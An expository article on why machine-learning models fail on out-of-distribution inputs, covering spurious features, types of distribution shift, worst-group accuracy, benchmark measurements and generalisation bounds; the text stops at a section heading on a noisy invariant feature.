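# Failure modes of out-of-distribution generalisation: when and why models fail on inputs unlike their training data

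## What it means to test a model outside its training distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on inputs from a different source, or under different conditions, than its training examples. The distribution here is the probability of each possible pair of an input and its correct label, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. Data that follow the same distribution as the training examples are in-distribution (ID), and a model's ordinary test score is its accuracy on new ID data.

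A model's ID and OOD scores can differ widely. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a neural network to name the animals in pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The network misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from the ten locations that had supplied the training pictures, and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. Both sets contained the same species in a similar overall mix, so the likely causes are differences in background and lighting. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the training locations. More recently, *WildIng* (2026) paired these data with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

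### Why the usual guarantee needs a single distribution

A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a guess $f(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores how bad the guess is when the true label is $y$. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set the problem out, the aim is a predictor with a small population risk, the average loss over everything the distribution $P$ can produce:

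$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody has access to $P$ itself, only to $n$ examples from it. So the learner minimises the empirical risk, the average loss on those examples:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is what people ordinarily mean by training a model.

A small $\hat R$ is evidence of a small $R$ if the examples are independent draws from $P$. Each example's loss then has expected value $R(f)$, and the average over many examples tends to be close to it. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a classifier fixed in advance, the probability that the error rate on $n$ fresh examples differs from the true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence.

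Training examples need more care, because the learner chose $f$ for doing well on them. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Bounds in learning theory include an extra term for this luck, which grows with the richness of the set of candidate predictors. A held-out test set avoids the problem, which is one reason it is popular.

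Both arguments assume that every loss in the average has expected value $R(f)$. If the model then receives data from another distribution, $Q$, the held-out average still converges to the risk under $P$, and more examples from $P$ do not bring it closer to the risk under $Q$. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives no guarantee across distributions, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out. Such a guarantee requires assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ are related, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that these assumptions are strong.

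### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The field's standard example is classifying photographs of cows and camels. In the training set, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, say 90% of each. In the out-of-distribution test set, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape gets everything right on both this set and ordinary test data, which has the same mix of backgrounds as the training set. One that uses only the background scores 90% on the ordinary data and 0% on the out-of-distribution set.

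Beery and colleagues opened their paper with a figure in which a commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence but did not give that label to cows on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) then presented cows and camels explicitly as a thought experiment. Some later papers, including *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), wrongly report that Beery and colleagues trained a cow-camel classifier and found that it failed. Their experiments used camera-trap images. The cow-camel example is therefore an illustration, and evidence that models behave this way has to come from elsewhere.

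A domain (or "environment") is one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution: one country's photographs, one hospital's scans, one camera. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two training domains, with cows on green pasture 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. This difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies by domain, whereas the link between cows and their shape holds in both. ERM in its usual form pools the data and discards the record of which domain each picture came from. If the two domains contribute equal numbers of cows, 85% of the cows in the pooled data are on grass, and the difference between the domains is lost. Shuffling can also remove such differences from benchmarks. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of the popular MNIST version mixed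 the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

In domain generalisation, a model learns from several labelled domains and then makes predictions in a domain that contributed no training data. This is harder than domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the new domain could in principle be anything, so the learner has to assume that some statistical regularity carries over from the training domains. An invariant feature, such as the animal's shape in the example, has the same relation to the label in every domain under consideration. A spurious feature, such as the background, correlates with the label in training, but that correlation can change later. Having several training domains helps to distinguish the two kinds of feature only if the spurious correlation differs between those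 domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states this condition for the method of Arjovsky and colleagues. If 90% of the cows had stood on grass in both countries, comparing the countries would not have shown that grass was a spurious feature.

Some guarantees do survive a change of distribution, at a price. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ of a classifier $h$ in a target domain by its error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ in the source domain plus two further terms. Leaving out the part that comes from finite samples, the bound is

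$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error over both domains that any one available classifier achieves. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is the largest change from source to target in how often any two available classifiers disagree.

We can apply the bound to the cows and camels example, with "go by shape" and "go by background" as the only available classifiers. The shape rule is perfect in both domains, so $\lambda = 0$. The two rules disagree on 10% of the training distribution and 100% of the swapped one, so the middle term is 0.9. For the background rule, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, which matches its 100% error after the swap. For the shape rule, the bound is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, though its actual error is zero. The bound is correct in both cases but nearly useless for choosing between the rules. Which rule a learner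 ends up with depends on how it learns, and the theory for that starts with linear classifiers.

### Margins, and where gradient descent is heading

A linear classifier computes $h(x) = w\cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus an optional constant (the intercept), and predicts a class from the sign of the result. With labels $y = +1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, the margin of an example is $y\,h(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm $\lVert w\rVert$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A correctly classified example's distance from the decision boundary is its margin divided by $\lVert w\rVert$, so the smallest norm puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example.

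Each photograph can be plotted as a point on two axes. The horizontal axis is shape, with camels at −1 and cows at +1, and the vertical axis is background, with sand at −1 and grass at +1. Every point falls on a corner of a square. The common combinations are cows on grass at top right and camels on sand at bottom left, and the rarer ones are cows on sand at bottom right and camels on grass at top left. In slides on the failure modes of OOD generalisation, Nagarajan draws 45 points at each common corner and 5 at each rare one.

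Suppose the training set has no cows on sand or camels on grass. The smallest weights that meet the margin requirements are ½ on shape and ½ on background, so the boundary runs diagonally between the cows on grass and the camels on sand. A cow on sand would lie exactly on that boundary. Now add one such cow to the training set. Its margin requirement is $w_{\text{shape}} - w_{\text{back}} + b \ge 1$, and the requirement for the camels on sand is $w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{back}} - b \ge 1$. Adding the two gives $w_{\text{shape}} \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are now 1 on shape and 0 on background. The boundary becomes a vertical line down the middle of the sheet, and adding ten thousand more cows on grass would not change it.

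People rarely compute a max-margin classifier directly when they train a neural network. They use gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A common loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for an example with margin $m$, which is never zero. If the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets all of them right, then scaling up that classifier's weights always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent the weights therefore grow without limit, but the predictions depend only on their direction.

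Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size, although nothing in the loss mentions margins. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the max-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The reason is the exponential in the loss. An example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so late in training nearly all of the remaining pull comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and those are the ones that fix the max-margin solution.

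The weights converge to the max-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance to that direction falls only like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by a thousand but only halves the distance. Training can therefore look finished, judging by the loss, while the direction of the weights is still far from the max-margin direction.

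The theorem covers plain gradient descent on linear classifiers without a separate intercept, and it extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting. Soudry and colleagues stress that adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different bias.

### Scoring the worst case

A model that does well in one unfamiliar domain may have been lucky in the choice of domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore set the goal as a small worst-case risk, the largest risk over a whole set $\mathcal{E}$ of domains:

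$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^{e}(f)$$

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use worst-case error over a set of domains rather than average error because practical datasets seldom have more than three or four training domains, far too few to represent a population of domains over which one could average. They define invariant features as those used by the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over the set, and all other features as spurious. Whether the background is spurious therefore depends on which domains are in the set. If cows always appeared on grass in every domain, the background would be a reliable cue.

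The choice of domains therefore matters a great deal. Arjovsky and colleagues include hypothetical ones, even a world with the Sun switched off. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worried that very broad sets produce models that guard against implausible disasters, so they chose a narrower set. They split the data into groups by label and spurious attribute, which for the animals would give the four corners of the square, and included every distribution that mixes those groups in some proportion. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The highest error over all mixtures is therefore the error on the worst group, and worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on that group, measures the worst case in one number.

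Sagawa and colleagues measured it on three tasks. For Waterbirds they pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. CelebA has photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. In MultiNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions. These are the test results for ordinary ERM training:

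| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 (entailment with a negation word) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The average hides the failure because the failing groups can be very small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so on test data with the same mix, a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. The models had fit the rare groups during training, with worst-group accuracy of at least 99.9% on the training examples in all three datasets.

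Worst-group accuracy remains a standard measure, but it requires the groups to be defined in advance and assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same at test time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) dropped the second assumption by changing the composition of the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of PDE, an earlier method, fell by about 34.7%.

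The Waterbirds result is odd when compared with the square of cows and camels. The bird in a Waterbirds picture determines the label by itself, and the training set includes waterbirds on land. In the square, a single cow on sand was enough to make the max-margin classifier ignore the background altogether. A model would have reason to use the background if the animals were often blurred or half hidden, since the background would then supply information that the shape lacks. Most of the theory before Nagarajan and colleagues worked with examples of roughly that kind. They asked a question that the square doesn't address, which is why a model uses the background when the animal's shape already determines the label.

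## Which part of the distribution has changed

There are two ways to split a joint distribution over inputs and labels into factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In this section, $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ is the distribution in use. The joint distribution of inputs and labels, $p(x,y)$, can be factored in two ways. The first is $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, the frequency of each input times the chance of each label given that input. The second is $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, the frequency of each label times the distribution of inputs given that label. Most of the standard names for distribution shifts describe a change in one factor while the other stays fixed. The names are useful because each type of shift needs a different remedy.

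### Four shifts and their repairs

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a survey taken near a college campus, which reaches too many people aged 25 or under. A model that predicts employment from such a survey trains on the wrong mix of ages, but it still sees the right chance of employment for each kind of person. The old data can therefore stand in for the new population, provided that each example counts in proportion to how much more common it has become:

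$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(f(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

This method, called importance weighting, fails if the test distribution $q$ produces inputs that the training distribution $p$ never does, because there are no examples of those inputs to weight. Large weights also waste data. If the test set has only cows on sand and camels on grass, the ten such animals in Nagarajan's plot of 100 cows and camels each get a weight of 10 and the other ninety get a weight of 0, so the estimate uses only ten examples.

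Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. A disease may become rarer, for instance, while looking the same in the people who have it. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% (it is positive for 90% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it is negative for 90% of people without it). In every 1,000 people:

| Prevalence | Sick people who test positive | Healthy people who test positive | Chance that a positive result means disease |
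|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |

The test is 90% accurate in both populations, but a doctor who still takes a positive result to mean a 50% chance of disease now overstates the risk by a factor of three. Correcting the prediction doesn't require retraining, only multiplying each class's predicted probability by $q(y)/p(y)$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here the value for disease is 0.5 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.1 and the value for health is 0.5 × 0.98/0.90 ≈ 0.544, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.1/0.644 ≈ 15.5%.

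A clinic could work out the new prevalence $\pi$ without diagnosing anyone. The share of positive results is $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, so a share of 11.6% gives $\pi = 2\%$. But this works only if $p(x\mid y)$ has not changed. If the prevalence had stayed at 10% and a new strain had cut the sensitivity to 26%, the share of positive results would also be 11.6%. The clinic would wrongly conclude that the disease had become rare, when the test was missing 74 of every 100 patients who had it.

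The new strain causes concept shift, a change in $p(y\mid x)$. The chance of disease after a negative result has risen from 1.2% to 8.4%. Label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, as the table shows, but it can be corrected with one number per class. Weighting the old records by their inputs can't correct concept shift, because the old records pair those inputs with out-of-date labels. Correcting it requires new labels or another input that accounts for the change, such as which strain a patient has.

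Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups while the distribution within each group stays the same. Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the classes. If the new proportions are known, the training examples can again be weighted, this time by group. If they aren't, a learner can minimise its loss on the worst mixture of groups, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

These names overlap, and which one applies can depend on what counts as the input. The swap from cows on grass to cows on sand is a subpopulation shift, because the training set contained all four combinations of animal and background. If $x$ is the whole picture, it is also a covariate shift, since a picture of a cow on sand has the same label in the training and test sets. If $x$ is only the background, it is a concept shift, since the chance that an animal on grass is a cow falls from 90% to zero.

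### New features and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, set out to measure what had changed in the image collections that the field uses as benchmarks. They assumed that some features of an image determine its label, as an animal's shape does, and that these features occur in both training and test data with the same relation to the label. Any harmful change must then come from the other features, $z$. They split the values of $z$ into a set $\mathcal{S}$ that occurs in only one of the two distributions and a set $\mathcal{T}$ that occurs in both, and defined one measure for each:

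$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

The diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, comes from features that are new or have disappeared. The correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, comes from shared features whose link to the label has changed. The square root gives little weight to features that rarely occur in one of the distributions. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

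If $z$ is the background and there are equal numbers of cows and camels, grass and sand each make up half of the backgrounds in both the training and test sets. From training to test, the chance of "cow" on grass falls by 0.9 and the chance of "camel" rises by 0.9, and the opposite happens on sand. The correlation shift is therefore 0.9 and the diversity shift is 0. If every test animal stood on snow, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

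Nobody can list the features of a real photograph, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to guess, from an image and its label, whether the image came from the training or the test environment. To guess well, the network has to extract features that differ between the two. They then estimated how densely each environment filled the space of those features, and assigned a region to $\mathcal{S}$ if one of the densities was close to zero there. They balanced the classes beforehand, because the definitions assume that there is no label shift. These are some of their estimates, averaged over five runs:

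| Dataset | What differs between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue slide | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between a digit and its colour | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
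| CelebA (modified) | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Link between object type and setting | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A newer test set for ImageNet | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most datasets have mainly diversity shift or mainly correlation shift. The camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues have almost pure diversity shift, as expected, since a new location brings scenery that the network has never seen. People can barely tell the photographs in ImageNet-V2 from those in ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition, but the estimated correlation shift between the two is nearly as large as in Colored MNIST, whose designers deliberately reversed the link between digits and colours.

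I̶t would be a mistake to read much into the decimals.

The estimate for Camelyon17 exceeds the measure's maximum of 1, and its error bar is almost as wide as the whole scale. When Ye and colleagues repeated the PACS estimate with other network designs, one run gave a diversity shift of 2.68.

They then trained fifteen algorithms designed for OOD generalisation, plus ERM, on seven of these datasets. An algorithm scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and −1 if it was below. On the four datasets with mostly diversity shift, three algorithms finished ahead of ERM: RSC, which hides the features that a network relies on most during training; MMD, which pulls the feature distributions of the domains together; and SagNet, which discourages reliance on style. All of them finished behind ERM on the three datasets with mostly correlation shift. VREx, which penalises differences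 in loss between domains, and GroupDRO, the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues, finished behind ERM on the diversity-shift datasets and ahead of it on the correlation-shift datasets. No algorithm beat ERM on both groups of datasets.

The pattern is plausible, but the margins behind it are thin. ERM's error bar on PACS was ±0.0, so MMD earned a full point there for scoring 81.7% against ERM's 81.5%. VREx and GroupDRO have positive scores only because of Colored MNIST, where VREx reached 56.3% and ERM reached 29.9%, so ERM did worse than guessing between two classes. On CelebA and NICO, both VREx and GroupDRO were within ERM's error bar. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues chose between trained models using data from the test domain, which a real user usually wouldn't have. A further test on ImageNet-V2 does fit the pattern. ERM scored 32.4%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%,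 the reverse of their order on the diversity datasets.

### Splitting a drop in performance

A large shift in a feature that a model ignores does no harm, so a measure of the shift is not a measure of the damage. Cai and colleagues split the damage itself, meaning the rise in a model's average loss between a training distribution $P$ and a target distribution $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ when labels follow the training relation, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the target relation. To isolate a change in $p(y\mid x)$, one has to compare $R_P$ with $R_Q$ on the same inputs, and this is only possible for inputs that occur in both distributions. They therefore defined a shared distribution $S$, concentrated on inputs that are common in both:

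$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The total change in loss is then a sum of three steps, from $P$ to $S$, from one labelling relation to the other, and from $S$ to $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]$ is large when inputs on which the model already had high error in training have become more common, and reweighting the training data may help. A large $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]$ indicates concept shift, which calls for new labels or new inputs. The term $\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$ is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, so the natural remedy is to collect examples of them.

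We can't sample from $S$ directly, but we can approximate it by weighting the samples from $P$ and $Q$, using a second classifier trained to predict which of the two an input came from. If the two samples are the same size, each training example is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from the target distribution, and each target example by the estimated probability that it came from the training distribution. Examples that the second classifier confidently assigns to the correct distribution therefore get little weight.

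In the cows and camels example, different choices of $x$ lead to different attributions, which are both correct but suggest different repairs. The swap raises the error rate of the classifier that relies on background by 90 points. If $x$ is the background alone, the two input distributions are identical, and the method attributes all 90 points to concept shift. If $x$ includes the animal's shape, the shared distribution consists of cows on sand and camels on grass. The classifier already got all of these wrong in training, so the method assigns all 90 points to the term for hard examples that have become more common.

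Cai and colleagues used the same effect to check their method on US census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving education out of the inputs. The model was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so people with the same recorded answers had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method attributed 6.29 points of the drop to concept shift, 0.78 to hard examples and 1.35 to unfamiliar ones, with standard errors of about one point. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

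Cai and colleagues also built two versions of the campus survey. When the training data had nobody over 25, the term for unfamiliar inputs was 17.21 points and the other two were close to zero. When young people were only overrepresented, that term fell to 5.15 points and the term for hard examples rose to 2.03. In this second version, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%, so it can work well even when the term for unfamiliar inputs is still the largest of the three. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between unfamiliar inputs and hard examples is somewhat arbitrary.

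Their satellite-image case involved a shift that nobody had engineered. The task was to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards, and with a different mix of world regions. The researchers compared ERM with a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns from unlabelled target images as well. A DANN looks for internal features that predict the label but make it hard to tell training images from target images. For each model, the researchers used its own final layer of features as $x$:

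| Source of the drop, in percentage points | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Hard examples became more common | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Labels changed for the same features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Unfamiliar features | 4.62 | 1.49 |

DANN reduced the two input terms together from 7.44 points to 1.74, as intended. But the total drop hardly changed, because the same internal features now went with different labels in the two periods. A network trained to match the features of two sets of images may do so by giving similar features to images that need different labels. The method would therefore have looked successful if judged only by how well the features matched.

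The decomposition requires some labelled target data, though less than training a new model would. It compares two distributions at a time and works only for average losses, so it doesn't apply directly to worst-group accuracy. If the two distributions have no inputs in common, no shared distribution exists and the method is invalid.

### Inputs that training never produced

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. The training data do not constrain what a model does on inputs outside the training support. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. These photographs fit the rule "name the animal", but they also fit the rule "name the animal if the pixel is red, and give the opposite answer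 if it is yellow". The two rules disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel, but they agree on every photograph from the training source, so collecting more data from that source cannot separate them.

Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the usual theory of generalisation doesn't explain why not. The obvious explanation is a preference for simpler rules, but such a preference requires a prior decision about which descriptions are basic. Aaronson and colleagues trace this problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. "Grue" means green until some future date and blue after it, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler, but for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" would mean "grue until the date and bleen after it".

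Their proposal is to take a list of $n$ features as given, and to prefer rules that depend on at most $k$ of them. In the emerald case the features are the time and the type of stone. "Emeralds are green" uses one feature and "emeralds are grue" uses two, so $k=1$ rules out grue. They then proved a guarantee for this kind of rule. Suppose the true rule $f$ uses at most $k$ features, and the learner sees at least

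$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples. Here $C$ is a constant, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules available on any $k$ features, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ that uses at most $k$ features and fits all the training examples has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, both in training and on any test distribution that gives the features used by $f$ or $h$ the same joint distribution as before. All the other features may change in any way whatever.

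The proof uses the fact that neither rule depends on the other features. Those features therefore cannot affect how often the two rules disagree, so the ordinary guarantee for a single distribution still applies. The term $k\log n$ is there because we don't know in advance which features matter. It grows slowly, only doubling when the number of candidate features goes from a thousand to a million.

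Aaronson and colleagues also proved a version of the guarantee that requires only partial overlap between the training and test distributions, rather than an exact match. If every event with a test probability of at least $\varepsilon$ was at least $r$ times as likely in training as in the test, the guarantee still holds, but it requires slightly more than $1/r$ times as many examples. In the cow and camel data, each rare combination makes up 5% of the training set and 50% of the swapped test set, so $r=0.1$.

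The condition on $h$ limits how much sparsity can help with spurious features. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. Sparsity excludes a rule that adds a pointless feature to a good one, but it gives no reason to prefer "go by shape" over "go by background", because both use a single feature and fit the data perfectly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the background rule will work after the swap, because the swap changes the joint distribution of shape and background.

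Adding a few cows on sand rules out the background rule, since it no longer fits every training example. The theorem does not apply to the seemingly similar case of Waterbirds, because the networks there were not limited to a few features. Those networks fitted the rare training pictures and still often failed on new ones of the same kind.

It is also unclear what counts as a feature of a photograph. A network's first layer mixes all the pixels, and a rule that uses one feature in one description may use thousands in another. Aaronson and colleagues extended their results to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, whatever those sums are. The choice of description then matters less, but the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$.

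For a practical illustration, they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, training on census data from California and testing on Texas. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and varying the penalty changed how many of the 711 input columns it used. These are its balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes):

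| Columns used, on average | New data from California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The Californian results give no reason to prefer 102 columns to 702, but the difference in Texas is more than nine points. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association and not a test of their theorem, because they checked the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns the columns' joint distribution. Part of the fall in performance in Texas may also come from how they prepared the data. Categories that appeared only in California became columns of zeros for Texas, so any weight on those columns had no effect there.

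### What an error bound can promise

As Aaronson and colleagues note, a 2010 impossibility theorem by Ben-David, Lu and others shows that no bound on target error can be guaranteed without assuming some relation between the two distributions. The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expresses that relation through its disagreement term and the joint error $\lambda$. In the red pixel example, the disagreement term takes its largest possible value, because "Name the animal" and its yellow-pixel variant disagree on 0% of the training photographs and 100% of the new ones. The bound on the target error is therefore at least 1, even for a classifier that doesn't use the pixel. $\lambda$ is a separate problem because it depends on target labels, which a learner in this setting usually doesn't have.

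Later bounds replaced $\lambda$ with an explicit term for concept shift. For example, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average has no definite value when the supports differ. If the source domain never produces an animal on snow, nothing determines how the source rule would label one, so the term can take any value.

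Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing labels at neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, plus a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. The covariate shift $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the cost of this pairing, and the concept shift $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average difference between the partners' labels. The target error then satisfies

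$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}$$

where $L_h$ is the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs, and $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ are the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction and in the true label. The bound covers regression as well as classification, and it allows for noisy labels.

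The square of cows and camels shows how tight the bound is. We score the labels 0 and 1, use the absolute error as the loss, and ignore the small penalty. Moving from the training set to the swapped set shifts 90% of the animals by a distance of 2, so $S_{\text{cov}} = 1.8$. A cow on grass is equally far from a cow on sand and from a camel on grass, so half of the moved animals get a partner of the other species. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is therefore 0.45, although no picture's label has changed. For the shape rule, $L_h$ is ½ and the bound is 0 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, while the bound for the background rule is 1.45. Neither bound is informative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

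If we now stretch the shape axis so that camels are at −2 and cows at +2, every animal gets a partner of its own species, and $S_{\text{cpt}}$ falls to zero. The bound becomes 0.45 for the shape rule and 1 for the background rule, whose true error after the swap is also 1. The bound can therefore be useful or useless for the same data, depending on whether the representation puts animals of the same species close together.

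Chen and Xia found that the estimated bound followed the test error closely on Colored MNIST. On PACS it was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error. Estimating $S_{\text{cpt}}$ requires labels from the target domain, and with those labels the target error can be measured directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining errors than for predicting them. Chen and Xia used it this way in their third task, which came from a public contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes. Thousands of entrants had struggled to build a model that worked on unfamiliar enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 families, computed the bound for each of 120 others, and traced the failure mainly to concept shift, meaning that similar inputs were paired with different temperatures in different families.

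## Five conditions that make a task easy, and what fails when each is broken

An error bound limits how much a change in the data can hurt a classifier, but it doesn't explain why the classifier learned to depend on the background. To find out, Nagarajan and colleagues listed five difficulties that could make a classifier fail, wrote a condition to exclude each one, and checked whether ordinary training still failed on tasks that met all five conditions.

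They call a task "easy to learn" if it meets all five conditions:

- The invariant features determine the label, so the classifier $h^*$ with the smallest worst-case error makes no errors in any domain.
- The distribution of the invariant features, $p(x_{\text{inv}})$, is the same in every domain.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant ones: $x_{\text{sp}} \perp x_{\text{inv}} \mid y$. Once we know that a picture shows a camel, the background tells us nothing more about the camel's exact shape.
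- The spurious feature is a single number that takes only two values in training, $-B$ and $+B$, like sand and grass.
- The input lists the two kinds of feature side by side, $x = (x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{sp}})$, without mixing them.

For each condition they also described a small task that breaks it and produces a distinct kind of failure.

### A noisy invariant feature

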